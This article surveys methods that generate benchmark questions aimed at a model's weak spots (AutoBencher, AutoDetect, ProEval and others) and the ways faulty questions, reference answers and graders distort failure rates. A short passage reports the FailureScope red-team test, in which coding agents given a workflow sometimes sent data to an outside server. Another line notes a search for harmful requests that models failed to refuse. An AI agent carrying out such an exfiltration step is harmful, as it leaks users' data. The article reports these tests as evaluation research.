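*BenchEvolver* (2026) reduces the conflict by checking whether a task is sound before measuring how hard it is. It starts from programming problems that models already solve. The generator changes the solution so that the old method no longer works, then writes a problem statement and tests to fit the new program. Running that program produces the reference answers.

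To check the task, a model that sees only the statement writes a simple program that tries every possibility. The pipeline compares this program's results with the reference program's and with outputs that a model predicts from the statement, and it repairs or rejects the task if they disagree. Target models then attempt the sound tasks several times, and the pipeline accepts a task only if they fail it more often than the original task. It also rejects "false difficulty", such as ambiguous wording and unnatural special cases.

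Starting from the solution worked much better than starting from the problem statement. With GPT-5.4-mini as the generator, the full method produced an acceptable harder task for 45 of 65 original problems, and a separate model judged 97.7% of the accepted tasks valid. When the same generator wrote the problem statement first, it succeeded for 29 of the 65, and 79.3% of those tasks were judged valid.

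Across eight models, the average success rate fell from 87.0% on a set of hard original problems to 45.7% on their new versions. Some of that drop was inevitable because the pipeline had selected tasks that its two target models failed. But models that weren't used in the selection also did much worse. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.1% to 62.3%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 83.7% to 23.2%.

The new tasks also helped with training. The researchers had gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, write harder versions of problems it had solved in all five attempts. Its best score on a separate set of hard problems rose from 40.0% to 45.1% after training on the original problems alone, and to 48.7% after training on the original and harder problems together. For this experiment, the pipeline kept only new tasks that the model solved at least once. Tasks that a model never solves add little to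 reinforcement learning because they earn no reward, but a tester would want to keep them.

The validity check is strongest when a simple program can try every possibility, but this is often impractical for the scientific programming problems that *BenchEvolver* also covers. For those problems, a model writes its own solution from the statement, and the pipeline runs that solution on the tests. If the solution fails, the statement may be unclear or the problem may have been too hard for the model. Answer-Consistency has the same uncertainty.

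## How do pipelines use a model's wrong answers to choose the next topics?

A pipeline that measures a model's failures can use them to choose the next topics as well as to accept or reject finished tasks. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of questions on the First World War but only 60% of those on medieval trade law. If the generator is given both scores, it can propose more topics like medieval trade law.

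The loop has four steps:

1. The generator proposes topics.
2. It writes some questions on each topic, with reference answers.
3. The target model answers them, and a judge grades the answers.
4. The program adds the results to the generator's prompt, and the generator proposes new topics.

The target model is only presumed to fail these questions until grading shows which ones it gets wrong. Nobody retrains the generator during this process, so its only information about the target is the list of results in its prompt.

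### How AutoBencher scores a topic

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, treated the choice of topic as an optimization problem. Their program compares short descriptions, such as "timeline of the Industrial Revolution", on four measures:

- Salience is whether the topic matters, and the answer is yes or no. A topic in history, economics or science counts as salient if its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. The researchers judged mathematics topics by hand.
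- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, or 1 minus the highest accuracy.
- Separability is how far apart the models' accuracies are, measured as their average distance from the mean.
- Novelty is how badly older tests predict the models' ranking on the new questions. A linear regression predicts each model's accuracy from its results on existing tests. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the predicted and actual accuracies.

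Among the salient topics, the program picks the one with the highest value of:

novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

The factor of 10 is there because separability is usually a much smaller number than the other two.

Suppose older tests predict that model A will do best, followed by B and then C. On the new questions, B gets 60%, A gets 50% and C gets 40%. The best model misses 40% of the questions, so the difficulty is 0.4. The mean accuracy is 50% and the average distance from it is 6.7 percentage points, so the separability is 0.067. Because A and B swapped places, the rank correlation (by Spearman's formula) is 0.5, and so is the novelty. The total is 0.5 + 0.4 + (10 × 0.067), or 1.57.

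A topic can also get a high novelty score by chance, because when several models are almost equally accurate, a few lucky answers are enough to change their ranking.

### Eight rounds of search

In each of eight rounds, GPT-4 Turbo proposed five topics, the program dropped those that weren't salient, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 questions on each remaining topic. The models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo and two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral 7B, and GPT-4 Turbo graded their answers. The next round's prompt listed the earlier topics with the tested model's accuracy on each, and instructed GPT-4 Turbo to propose topics on which accuracy would be low.

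The feedback steers the search only towards low accuracy, because novelty and separability depend on the results of all 17 models in the study, and testing every model in every round would cost too much. The program calculates the full score after the last round, and the generator then writes 300 to 500 questions on the winning topic.

One search costs about $15. In principle it covers 40 topics and 2,000 questions, but Li and colleagues mention roughly 20 topics per run, presumably because the salience filter removed the others. Testing all 17 models, first to choose the topic and then to score them on the final questions, added about $45 in fees.

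The generator also had material that the target couldn't see. For history, economics and science, this was a set of Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, the generator wrote Python code alongside each question, and the code's output became the reference answer. For other languages, it wrote the question in English and a translation system translated it. This material made the questions much harder. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote economics questions without the articles, both it and Claude 3 Opus answered every one correctly, and the median model got 95%.

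### What the feedback added

The researchers compared their questions with existing human-written tests. For history, economics and science, they used subjects from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They also ran a version without feedback, in which the generator had to propose important, difficult and varied topics.

| Subject | Questions | Novelty | Separability | Difficulty |
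|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Human-written | 0.05 | 0.031 | 0.103 |
| History | Generated, no feedback | 0.24 | 0.037 | 0.257 |
| History | Generated, with feedback | 0.39 | 0.042 | 0.440 |
| Economics | Human-written | 0.13 | 0.011 | 0.056 |
| Economics | Generated, no feedback | 0.34 | 0.021 | 0.206 |
| Economics | Generated, with feedback | 0.43 | 0.026 | 0.321 |
| Science | Human-written | 0.22 | 0.020 | 0.400 |
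| Science | Generated, no feedback | 0.35 | 0.024 | 0.144 |
| Science | Generated, with feedback | 0.39 | 0.031 | 0.475 |
| Other languages | Human-written | 0.24 | 0.043 | 0.606 |
| Other languages | Generated, with feedback | 0.57 | 0.047 | 0.113 |
| Mathematics | Human-written | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.386 |
| Mathematics | Generated, with feedback | 0.84 | 0.122 | 0.514 |

Feedback made the questions harder in all three subjects tested, most of all in science. It had less effect on novelty, where the error ranges with and without feedback overlap. This is to be expected, since the scores in the prompt measure only accuracy.

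Li and colleagues report average gains over the human-written tests of 27% in novelty, 22% in difficulty and 1% in separability. They write that the gains hold in every domain, but their table contradicts this. In other languages, the best model missed 61% of the human-written questions but only 11% of the generated ones. In mathematics, the generated questions separated the models less well than the human-written ones did. They also report that the version without feedback beat the human-written tests on every measure, but its science questions were much easier.

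The three reported averages match those for history, economics and science alone. Across all five subjects, difficulty rises by about 6 percentage points on average, and separability falls slightly. The multilingual row may contain a misprint, since the paper puts the lower difficulty in bold, as if it were the better result.

Question format could also explain some of the gain in difficulty. A model that guesses on a four-option MMLU question is right a quarter of the time, whereas AutoBencher's questions require a written answer. Comparing the versions with and without feedback avoids this problem, so it gives better evidence that the loop works.

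A search finds one of several topics the model is weak on. When the researchers repeated the economics run with more randomness, the program chose trade disputes about rare-earth elements, which were about as difficult as its original topic.

### Fordism and the Permian extinction

The original economics topic was Fordism, the system of mass production associated with Henry Ford. Google's Gemini Pro ranked sixth of the 17 models on the human-written economics tests but 15th on Fordism, where it got 48% right. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, got 57%. In science, the program chose the Permian extinction, the most severe known, and Gemini Pro fell from seventh to 14th. Google has replaced that model several times since, so the scores are only of historical interest.

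A low score like this might come from a gap in Gemini Pro's knowledge or from the way GPT-4 Turbo wrote the questions. To find out which, the researchers paid crowdworkers to write challenging questions on the chosen topics with the help of Wikipedia. The table compares the difficulty of the three kinds of question.

| Subject | Human-written, general | Human-written, chosen topic | Generated, chosen topic |
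|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.056 | 0.130 | 0.321 |
| History | 0.103 | 0.269 | 0.440 |
| Science | 0.400 | 0.268 | 0.475 |

The questions people wrote were easier than the generated ones in every subject. They were also easier than the general test in science, but harder than the general tests in economics and history. The topics may explain part of that difficulty, and so may the change from multiple choice to written answers.

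Gemini Pro came 15th again on the crowdworkers' questions about Fordism. On their questions about the Permian, it came fifth, slightly better than its usual rank. Li and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on who writes the questions, but for Gemini Pro this is true only of Fordism.

The wording of some published questions could lower a model's score. For example, the reference answer to "What major advantage did Fordism bring to industrial production?" is that a factory needed fewer workers. A model could reasonably answer "cheaper goods", but a strict judge would mark it wrong.

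A question can test the wrong topic even when its reference answer is right. The mathematics topic was the probability of two dependent events, where the result of one changes the chances of the other. One published example asks for the chance of rolling a 1 on a die and then flipping tails on a coin. The answer given, 0.083, is correct, but the two events are independent. Using this set to judge a model's grasp of dependent events would be misleading.

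Human reviewers found wrong reference answers in about 5% of the questions. The rate was about 3% in mathematics and economics and 7% in history and science. Doctoral students checked the mathematics, and crowdworkers compared the other answers with Wikipedia. Comparing answers with Wikipedia can detect an answer that an article contradicts, but it would probably miss a question with several good answers.

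Crowdworkers rated AutoBencher's economics questions as slightly more important on average than MMLU's, but they rated 10% of AutoBencher's questions as having no importance, compared with 2% of MMLU's. This may be because popular Wikipedia articles can contain plenty of trivia.

Li and colleagues also ran the loop on safety, where it found kinds of harmful request that models often failed to refuse.

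### AutoDetect's three roles

AutoBencher gives the generator one score per topic. A month earlier, in June 2024, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDetect*, had described a loop that also works inside each topic, by showing the generator individual questions and the target's score on each. GPT-4 plays three roles:

- The Examiner builds a taxonomy of things to test, such as geometry within mathematics.
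- The Questioner writes five questions for each point in the taxonomy and then up to ten more, one at a time. Before each new question, it sees five earlier ones with the target's scores, and it has to write one that will score lower.
- The Assessor reads the questions on which the target did worst and suggests a new point to test. The Examiner decides whether to add it.

GPT-4 also writes the reference answers and scores the target's answers from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or below counts as a failure.

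The taxonomy grows differently for each target model. In a branch on simulated scenarios, the Assessor added historical, poetic and satirical scenarios for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but business, financial and humorous ones for Llama 2 7B.

Cheng and colleagues tested ten models, all now obsolete, on mathematics, Python coding and following detailed instructions. Average failure rates ranged from 21.5% for Llama 3 70B to 69% for Llama 2 7B. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed 50% of the mathematics questions, 33% of the coding tasks and 26% of the instruction tasks.

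The rates also depend on the search, because each model received different questions and the Questioner was designed to find ones that produced low scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo would therefore have failed much less often in ordinary use. Ranking the models by these rates still gave nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers (correlation 0.95).

Some failures were on simple tasks. Mistral Large had to find the angle opposite the longest side of a triangle with sides of 7, 24 and 25. It answered 82.82 degrees, but 7² + 24² = 25², so the angle is exactly 90 degrees.

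Three annotators checked 150 items. They considered 98% of the questions reasonable and 87.3% of the reference answers correct, and agreed with GPT-4's grading 88.7% of the time. However, at least one of the failures the paper highlights comes from a faulty question. Claude 3 Sonnet had to write a function that turns a Python set into a list in the set's original order, which is impossible because Python sets don't keep an order.

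### Training on the failures

A developer can also use the questions from the search as training data. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned six open models on about 1,000 of these questions, paired with reference answers from GPT-4, then tested them on standard benchmarks that the search hadn't used.

The weaker models improved a lot. Llama 2 70B went from 51.9% to 65.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Mistral 7B went from 32.9% to 40.9% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Llama 3 70B improved less, from 92.2% to 92.4% on GSM8K and from 79.3% to 81.1% on HumanEval.

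GPT-4 wrote the answers, so the models were also learning from a stronger model, as Alpaca did. The table gives a better idea of what the search contributed by comparing results for Llama 2 7B across different ways of finding questions. Cheng and colleagues adapted two earlier search methods, OPRO and PAIR, to look for low scores. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

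| Source of the training questions | Failure rate on instruction tasks | IFEval | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 32.3% | 18.9% | 13.4% |
| Self-Instruct | 20.4% | 35.7% | 21.5% | 14.6% |
| OPRO | 72.9% | 34.8% | 21.3% | 14.0% |
| PAIR | 62.3% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 15.2% |
| AutoDetect | 56.8% | 42.5% | 25.9% | 18.7% |

OPRO found the most failures on instruction tasks but produced the smallest improvement on IFEval. The researchers attribute this to OPRO and PAIR repeatedly exploiting the same few weaknesses, while AutoDetect used a taxonomy to spread out its questions. AutoDetect's instruction tasks had the least overlap in wording, which supports this explanation. The coding results fit it less well, because OPRO's tasks overlapped less than AutoDetect's but still improved the model less.

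Choosing questions based on the model's own results also seems to matter. Llama 2 7B improved more from questions chosen this way than from questions that a search chose using GPT-3.5 Turbo's results. This supports running the loop separately for each model, although the experiment covered only one model.

Pipelines can repeat the search after training the model. Llama 2 13B's IFEval score rose from 34.3% to 43.3% after one round of searching and training, to 45.4% after two and to 47.1% after three. Its failure rate on instruction tasks fell from 50.2% to 43.4%. Training the model on its failures halved those on simulated scenarios, but only reduced those on text formatting from 65.6% to 57.8%.

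Cheng and colleagues expect the method to become less effective as the target approaches GPT-4's level. By then the generator will have trouble writing questions too hard for the target, and the judge may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

*Agentic Adversarial QA for Improving Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) collects training questions for a specialist subject by comparing two models. A weak and a strong model answer the same question about a given text. Another model scores how much the answers disagree and explains the difference, and the program then has the question rewritten to increase the disagreement. However, ambiguous wording can also cause disagreement.

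### Looking near earlier failures

These loops all rely on the generator to predict what else the target might get wrong. In *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, Song, Ding and colleagues (2025) instead searched a collection of 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs by similarity.

The program starts with 40 paragraphs from a range of subjects. GPT-4o writes questions on each paragraph and rewords them so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing. If the target model gets more than half the questions on a paragraph wrong, the program uses embeddings to find similar paragraphs and draws the next 40 from those. It also tracks which failed paragraphs led to more failures, and stops searching for paragraphs similar to the ones that didn't.

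The eight target models got 38% of these questions wrong on average, compared with 30% of AutoBencher's. The cost per error was about a ninth of AutoBencher's. Five students checked 1,000 questions and found that the source paragraph supported every answer.

Choosing topics similar to those the model has already failed on is efficient, but it can limit testing to a narrow range of subjects. If the first 40 paragraphs include nothing on medieval trade law, the program may never test the model on it.

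The approach also assumes that a model that has failed on one topic will fail on related questions. *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from newer models. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote questions for one another over 3,600 rounds. The questioner could see its opponent's earlier answers and grades. Three other models had to accept each question and its reference answer before the opponent saw the question.

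Questioners chose from six domains and stayed in the same one for the next question 20.2% of the time after a failure, compared with 4.0% after a correct answer. The rules encouraged exploration by reducing the reward for repeated success in one domain, which helps explain why questioners usually switched domains even after a failure.

Models failed more often on new questions in domains where they had already failed. When the same questioner wrote the new questions, the failure rate was 31.4% in those domains and 7.1% in domains without an earlier failure. When a different model wrote them, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%.

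Part of that gap must come from differences in overall ability. GPT-5.2, which ran without extended reasoning, answered 67% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 99%. Most domains with an earlier failure will therefore come from the weaker models' results, because those models fail more often in every domain. The figures show that a failure is a useful hint about where to test next, but they don't establish that each model has its own weak subjects.

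Claude Opus 4.6 answered 91% of other models' questions correctly, but the judges rejected 30% of the questions it wrote, compared with 8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. For some of the rejected questions, the model that wrote the question gave a reference answer that contradicted its own working.

The feedback can also include reasons. *PQR* (2026) describes a system that searches for realistic user questions that make a question-answering assistant fail. After each round, a model explains why the questions did or didn't expose a weakness and suggests improvements. The next version of the generator's prompt can differ from the last by only one to three sentences, and it can't reuse earlier prompts or their strategies. The ban on reuse pushes the search away from weaknesses it has already found.

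### ProEval

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. The system, developed at Google DeepMind, starts from other models' results, so it can find failures before the target model has answered many questions.

The system has a pool of existing questions and a record of which models failed them. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts unknown values from similar known ones, estimates how likely the target is to fail each question and how uncertain that estimate is. The program then repeats these steps:

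1. It selects questions that the target will probably fail, with a preference for those where the prediction is uncertain. These become the hard examples.
2. It chooses a topic.
3. The generator sees the hard examples and the topic. It writes a new question on that topic that copies the examples' pattern of reasoning, along with a solution.
4. The target answers, and the result updates the predictions and the topic's record.

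The topic and the hard examples are deliberately independent, because a generator given three problems about counting apples will tend to write a fourth. If it also has to write about rock climbing, it can keep the structure of the problem but has to change the story.

A rule called UCB1, designed for gamblers' choices between slot machines, picks the topic. It gives each topic the value

f + √(2 ln N / n)

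where f is the share of questions on that topic that the target failed, n is the number of questions asked on it and N is the number asked overall. Suppose the program has asked 20 questions. Shopping has produced four failures in ten, travel one in eight and ages none in two. Their values are 1.17, 0.99 and 1.73, so the next question is about ages. It has the worst record, but the program has hardly tried it. As n grows, the second term shrinks and the failure rate matters more.

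Huang and colleagues call the third component tuned prompt features. These are embeddings adjusted with past results to increase the similarity between questions that models tend to fail together.

In the main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 100 questions per run for Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer. One set imitated GSM8K, and the other contained yes/no questions that require several facts. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash failed.

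| What guided the new questions | School mathematics | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.3% | 30.3% |
| A random topic | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| Random examples | 6.3% | 22.3% |
| Hard examples | 27.7% | 40.3% |
| Hard examples and tuned features | 20.7% | 33.0% |
| Hard examples and a chosen topic | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| All three | 20.7% | 33.0% |

The hard examples account for most of the gain, and random examples from the same pool didn't help at all. Adding a topic raised the failure rate slightly in mathematics but lowered it a lot on the yes/no questions. It also made the yes/no questions a little more varied, from 0.71 to 0.74 on a combined measure of topics and embeddings, while the mathematics questions stayed at 0.73. Tuned features lowered the failure rate in three of the four comparisons.

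Huang and colleagues write that their methods consistently beat unguided generation, but one version did worse on the yes/no questions, with 26.0% against 30.3% for unguided generation. The advantage was clearer with some other target models. GPT-5 failed 18.9% of the yes/no questions generated by the system with all three components, compared with 5.1% of the unguided ones.

A tester may not need to generate new questions. When the program picked likely failures from the existing pool instead, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 30% of the selected mathematics questions and 48% of the selected yes/no questions. The mathematics failure rate was about the same as for the best generated set, and the yes/no rate was higher than for any generated set. However, the selected questions are less varied, and a pool eventually runs out.

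### When the generator's mistakes enter the loop

Some of the failures that ProEval found came from bad questions. The four co-authors solved 80 of the generated questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro's reference answer was right for 90%. On five of the other eight, the target model had made the same mistake as Gemini, so the grading missed a real error. Huang and colleagues conclude that their failure rates are, if anything, too low.

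That conclusion assumes that the questions have correct answers, but several of the five mathematics problems that the paper lists as Gemini 2.5 Flash failures don't. One involves dividing 85 jelly beans, an odd number, equally between two bowls. In another, a contestant answers 15 questions and gets three times as many right as wrong, which would require 3.75 wrong answers. A puzzle about two people's ages makes one of them both 25.5 and about 13.3 years old. The fourth problem is to find the area left over around four square panels, but it doesn't give their size.

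Five examples are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that bad questions are much more common among the failures than in the sample of 80, which also included questions the target got right. Huang and colleagues argue that the comparison between methods is still fair because every method used the same generator. But a generator that has to imitate hard problems will tend to add conditions, and each added condition could introduce a contradiction. Guided generation may produce more bad questions as well as more difficult ones.

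The loop can then make the problem worse. If Gemini 3 Pro often writes contradictory problems about ages, the target will appear to fail at ages, and UCB1 will choose that topic more often. The program would then be selecting topics where the generator is weak. ProEval limits the damage by taking its hard examples only from the existing pool, so a bad new question can't be used as an example for later ones. ProEval could limit the damage further by checking each question before counting the result, as the judges did in Chen and colleagues' tournament.

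## When does a wrong answer show a weakness in the model?

An answer can be marked wrong because of a fault in the model, the question, the reference answer or the grader. ProEval counted the problem about sharing 85 jelly beans equally between two bowls as a failure by Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the problem has no correct answer. Before training a model on its failures or calling it weak at something, a developer has to find out which failures came from the model.

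Most failed items have one of five causes.

| Cause | What happens if the model tries again | How a tester can check |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the model's knowledge or skill | It usually fails again, including on reworded versions | Write several variants with verified answers |
| A wrong reference answer | It fails whenever it answers correctly | Have someone solve the question without seeing the reference answer |
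| An ambiguous or unsolvable question | It fails every time or only sometimes, depending on how it reads the question | Ask several people what the question means |
| A grader's mistake | It often fails again, especially if it writes its answer in an unusual form | Compare the grade with a second judge's or a person's |
| A slip | It usually succeeds | Repeat the question many times |

Repeating a question identifies the slips, but failures from the other causes can recur just as reliably as those from a real gap.

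### Faulty questions and mistaken graders

Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, checked all 4,428 competition problems in Omni-MATH, a widely used mathematics test. They marked 247 as impossible to solve from the text or unsuitable for grading against a short reference answer. One requires the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure is missing. GPT-5 correctly asked for the figure, but the judge marked this response wrong because the reference answer was 23. Another requires an estimate, scored by its closeness to the exact value. GPT-5's estimate deserved 18.44 out of 20 points, but the judge marked it wrong because it wasn't exact.

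The researchers then removed the 247 problems and had both Omni-Judge, the model normally used with this test, and GPT-5 mini grade the same answers to the rest. Gemini 3 Pro moved to first place among five models when GPT-5 mini graded the answers.

Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed. Fourteen involved a fault in the dataset. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the rest, mostly because it treated equal expressions as different. In one case, the only difference was a simplified fraction.

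The judges also disagreed more on harder problems. Omni-Judge scored Gemini 3 Pro 3.3 points lower than GPT-5 mini did on the easiest problems and 12 points lower on the hardest. A tester who relied on Omni-Judge would have overestimated Gemini 3 Pro's trouble with hard mathematics.

A better judge doesn't help when the reference answer is wrong. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference answer lists (2, 1), (3, 1) and their reversals, but (9, 2) also works, since 17 divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general solution that includes every pair. Following its instruction to treat the reference answer as correct, GPT-5 mini marked this solution wrong, while the weaker Omni-Judge marked it right.

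Judges can be even less reliable when they have to decide what a model did. In *FailureScope*, Saban (2026) gave coding agents a workflow whose last step would send data to an outside server. For one version of the attack, a judge reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had complied in all 30 runs, but the test environment recorded no network commands. The model had only described what the script would do. In another version, the judge reported no successful attacks, but the model had made the network connection in 30% of runs.

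### The effect of wrong reference answers

The earlier example, with 20 bad questions in 1,000, is one case of a general pattern. Suppose 5% of a test's reference answers are wrong, about the rate reviewers found in AutoBencher's questions. Assume that these faults are unrelated to what the model knows, and that every answer to a faulty question is marked wrong, whether or not it is correct.

If a model answers 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, the grader marks those 100 answers wrong along with 45 correct ones, so 31% of the answers it marks wrong are actually correct. If the model answers only 20 wrong, the grader marks 69 answers wrong, and 49 of them (71%) are actually correct.

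In general, if w is the share of wrong reference answers and e is the model's true error rate, the share of false failures is:

w(1 − e) / (w(1 − e) + e)

The last column of the table shows how many wrong reference answers a test can have before more than a tenth of the marked failures are false.

| Model's true error rate | False failures if 5% of references are wrong | False failures if 1% are wrong | Wrong references allowed for 10% false failures |
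|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 4% | 1 in 36 |
| 10% | 31% | 8% | 1 in 81 |
| 5% | 49% | 16% | 1 in 171 |
| 2% | 71% | 33% | 1 in 441 |
| 1% | 83% | 50% | 1 in 891 |

Testing a better model therefore requires fewer wrong reference answers. They also make improvement look smaller than it is. When the true error rate falls from 10% to 2%, a drop of four fifths, the marked error rate in this example falls only from 14.5% to 6.9%.

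Audits of real benchmarks have found the same problem. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks that ask a model to fix an issue in existing software, and automatic tests grade the result. Three experts had reviewed each task, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were still invalid.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, so more than half of what looked like o3's most persistent weaknesses were at least partly faults in the test. These flaws affect about 82 tasks, which puts the share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark at 16% or more.

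The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a detail the description didn't mention. One test passes only if the solution includes a function named "get_annotation", a name the model would have to guess. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests cover three.

Flawed tasks can also produce false successes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which suggests that it drew on training data for the requirement missing from the task.

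OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are also broken. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on its public tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

Mathematics tests have similar flaws. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of its very difficult problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but had not finished checking them by hand.

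One remedy is to clean a test until a reliable model should score 100%, so that any mistake the model makes deserves attention. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) does this with sets that include six in mathematics, from single operations to high school problems. It then looks for the hardest set on which a model makes no mistakes. Cleaning a test this thoroughly takes a lot of checking, but it is more feasible for simple questions than for research-level ones.

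### Tests made from questions that models fail

Keeping only the questions that models fail makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong reference answers, and a model correctly answers 80% of the 950 sound ones. If the organisers discard every question where the model's answer matches the reference, 190 sound questions remain. All 50 faulty ones may remain too, because a correct answer doesn't match their references. If they do, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, or to 34% if the model correctly answers 90% of the sound questions.

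Humanity's Last Exam excluded any question that a leading AI model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). Low scores on its first release were therefore partly a result of this selection.

Experts reviewed the questions that were left, but many faults remained. *Humanity's Last Exam* cites a July 2025 analysis that estimated about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. Besides the wrong physics answers mentioned earlier, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports that the researchers dropped 11 of their 90 main questions during labelling. Some were contradictory or made no physical sense, and three described an imaginary universe without enough rules to determine an answer. The filter probably isn't the only cause of these faults, since expert questions are hard to check however the organisers choose them.

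A test whose questions are selected to be hard for one model may also rank models unfairly. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 language models, all small by today's standards. Each model took a turn as the adversary, and the questions it found easy were removed from four existing test sets.

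The procedure, called AFLite, works as follows:

1. The researchers partly train the adversary on the task and use it to turn each question into a list of numbers.
2. They train many simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, using those numbers as input.
3. They remove the test questions that enough of the classifiers answer correctly.
4. They repeat the process until few easy questions are left.

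They then tested all 18 models, trained separately, on the questions that remained. Filtering with stronger adversaries made the test harder for all of them. On MNLI, where a model labels one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or doing neither, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%.

The models' ranking on the filtered tests changed with the choice of adversary, especially on MNLI and a similar set. One reason is that nearly all the scores fell between 35% and 45%, so a few answers could move a model several places. On two sets of common-sense questions, stronger models still tended to score higher, though the order varied there too.

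Models built on the same base model as the adversary dropped the most in the rankings. They usually fell several places and never rose. Part of that drop came from how the test questions were selected. A developer who collects one model's failures and then uses them to compare it with a competitor would give the competitor an advantage.

Filtering also favoured disputed questions. Five people had labelled each question in MNLI and the similar set, and they agreed less on the questions that remained when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining questions were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a test is.

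People who write questions to fool a model can cause the same bias. In the later rounds of the ANLI dataset, where crowdworkers tried to fool RoBERTa-large, that model scored well below chance, while most others scored about at chance. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on filtering because Phang and colleagues had only two such datasets.

### Slips and Humanity's First Exam

Some failures are real but don't recur, so a single failure may mean little. Kelly and colleagues' Humanity's First Exam shows this, because they built it from easy questions that some model had got wrong.

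They started with social media posts that showed new models making simple mistakes, then added prompts from public lists of failures and elementary-level exams to make a trial set of 500 prompts. They used this set to identify 23 narrow abilities and wrote new questions that each tested one of them, so that a wrong answer would show a weakness in that ability.

Each question had to cause at least one error in 20 answers from five models. Reviewers also had to find it easy to explain, solvable without special knowledge, and surprising for a leading model to fail. The 321 questions that passed were the starting material for the final test, which has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

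Suppose a question is no harder than other easy questions, and every model gets 5% of its answers wrong at random. The chance of at least one error in 20 answers is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With an error rate of 1%, it is 18%. Many questions could therefore meet the selection requirement of one error in 20 answers through random errors alone.

The five best models that Kelly and colleagues tested got 96% to 98% right on a single try and succeeded at least once in every family. Their rate of getting a whole family right every time averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some of these models may have been better than the five used to select the questions in May and June 2026, but chance failures would also tend to disappear on a new try.

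These five models were therefore unreliable within some families, but they didn't fail any family completely. Some of their failures may still have been consistent errors rather than slips. A model might count the coffee mugs correctly in three pictures and miscount them every time in the fourth. To tell a consistent error from a slip, a tester needs repeated results for each question as well as a score for the family.

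Asking the question ten more times is often enough to identify a random error. A model that errs at random on 3% of its answers has less than a 4% chance of making two or more errors in ten further tries. Two new errors would therefore suggest that the question exposes a gap in the model or is itself faulty.

A pattern across many questions is better evidence of a weakness than one failure. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that visual perception errors accounted for 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Mistakes about position, direction or path made up 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects made up 23%. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text and symbols. Together, these results point to a weakness in vision.

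The scores don't measure how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions, because the questions were chosen for having caused errors that seemed surprising. A public competition for new questions, open until December 15, 2026, has a similar bias because it asks for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

### Is the worst topic really a weakness?

Grouping failures by topic introduces another kind of selection. Suppose a tester asks 50 questions on each of 40 topics, and the model's true accuracy is 80% on all of them. It has no weak topic, but luck will make its scores differ. The standard deviation of each score is:

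√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

The standard deviation is 5.7 percentage points, so the lowest of 40 such scores will typically be about two standard deviations below the 80% average, or 68%. Reporting that topic as a 12-point weakness would mistake chance variation for a weakness in the model. Testing more topics widens the gap, and with 400 topics the lowest score would typically be 62%.

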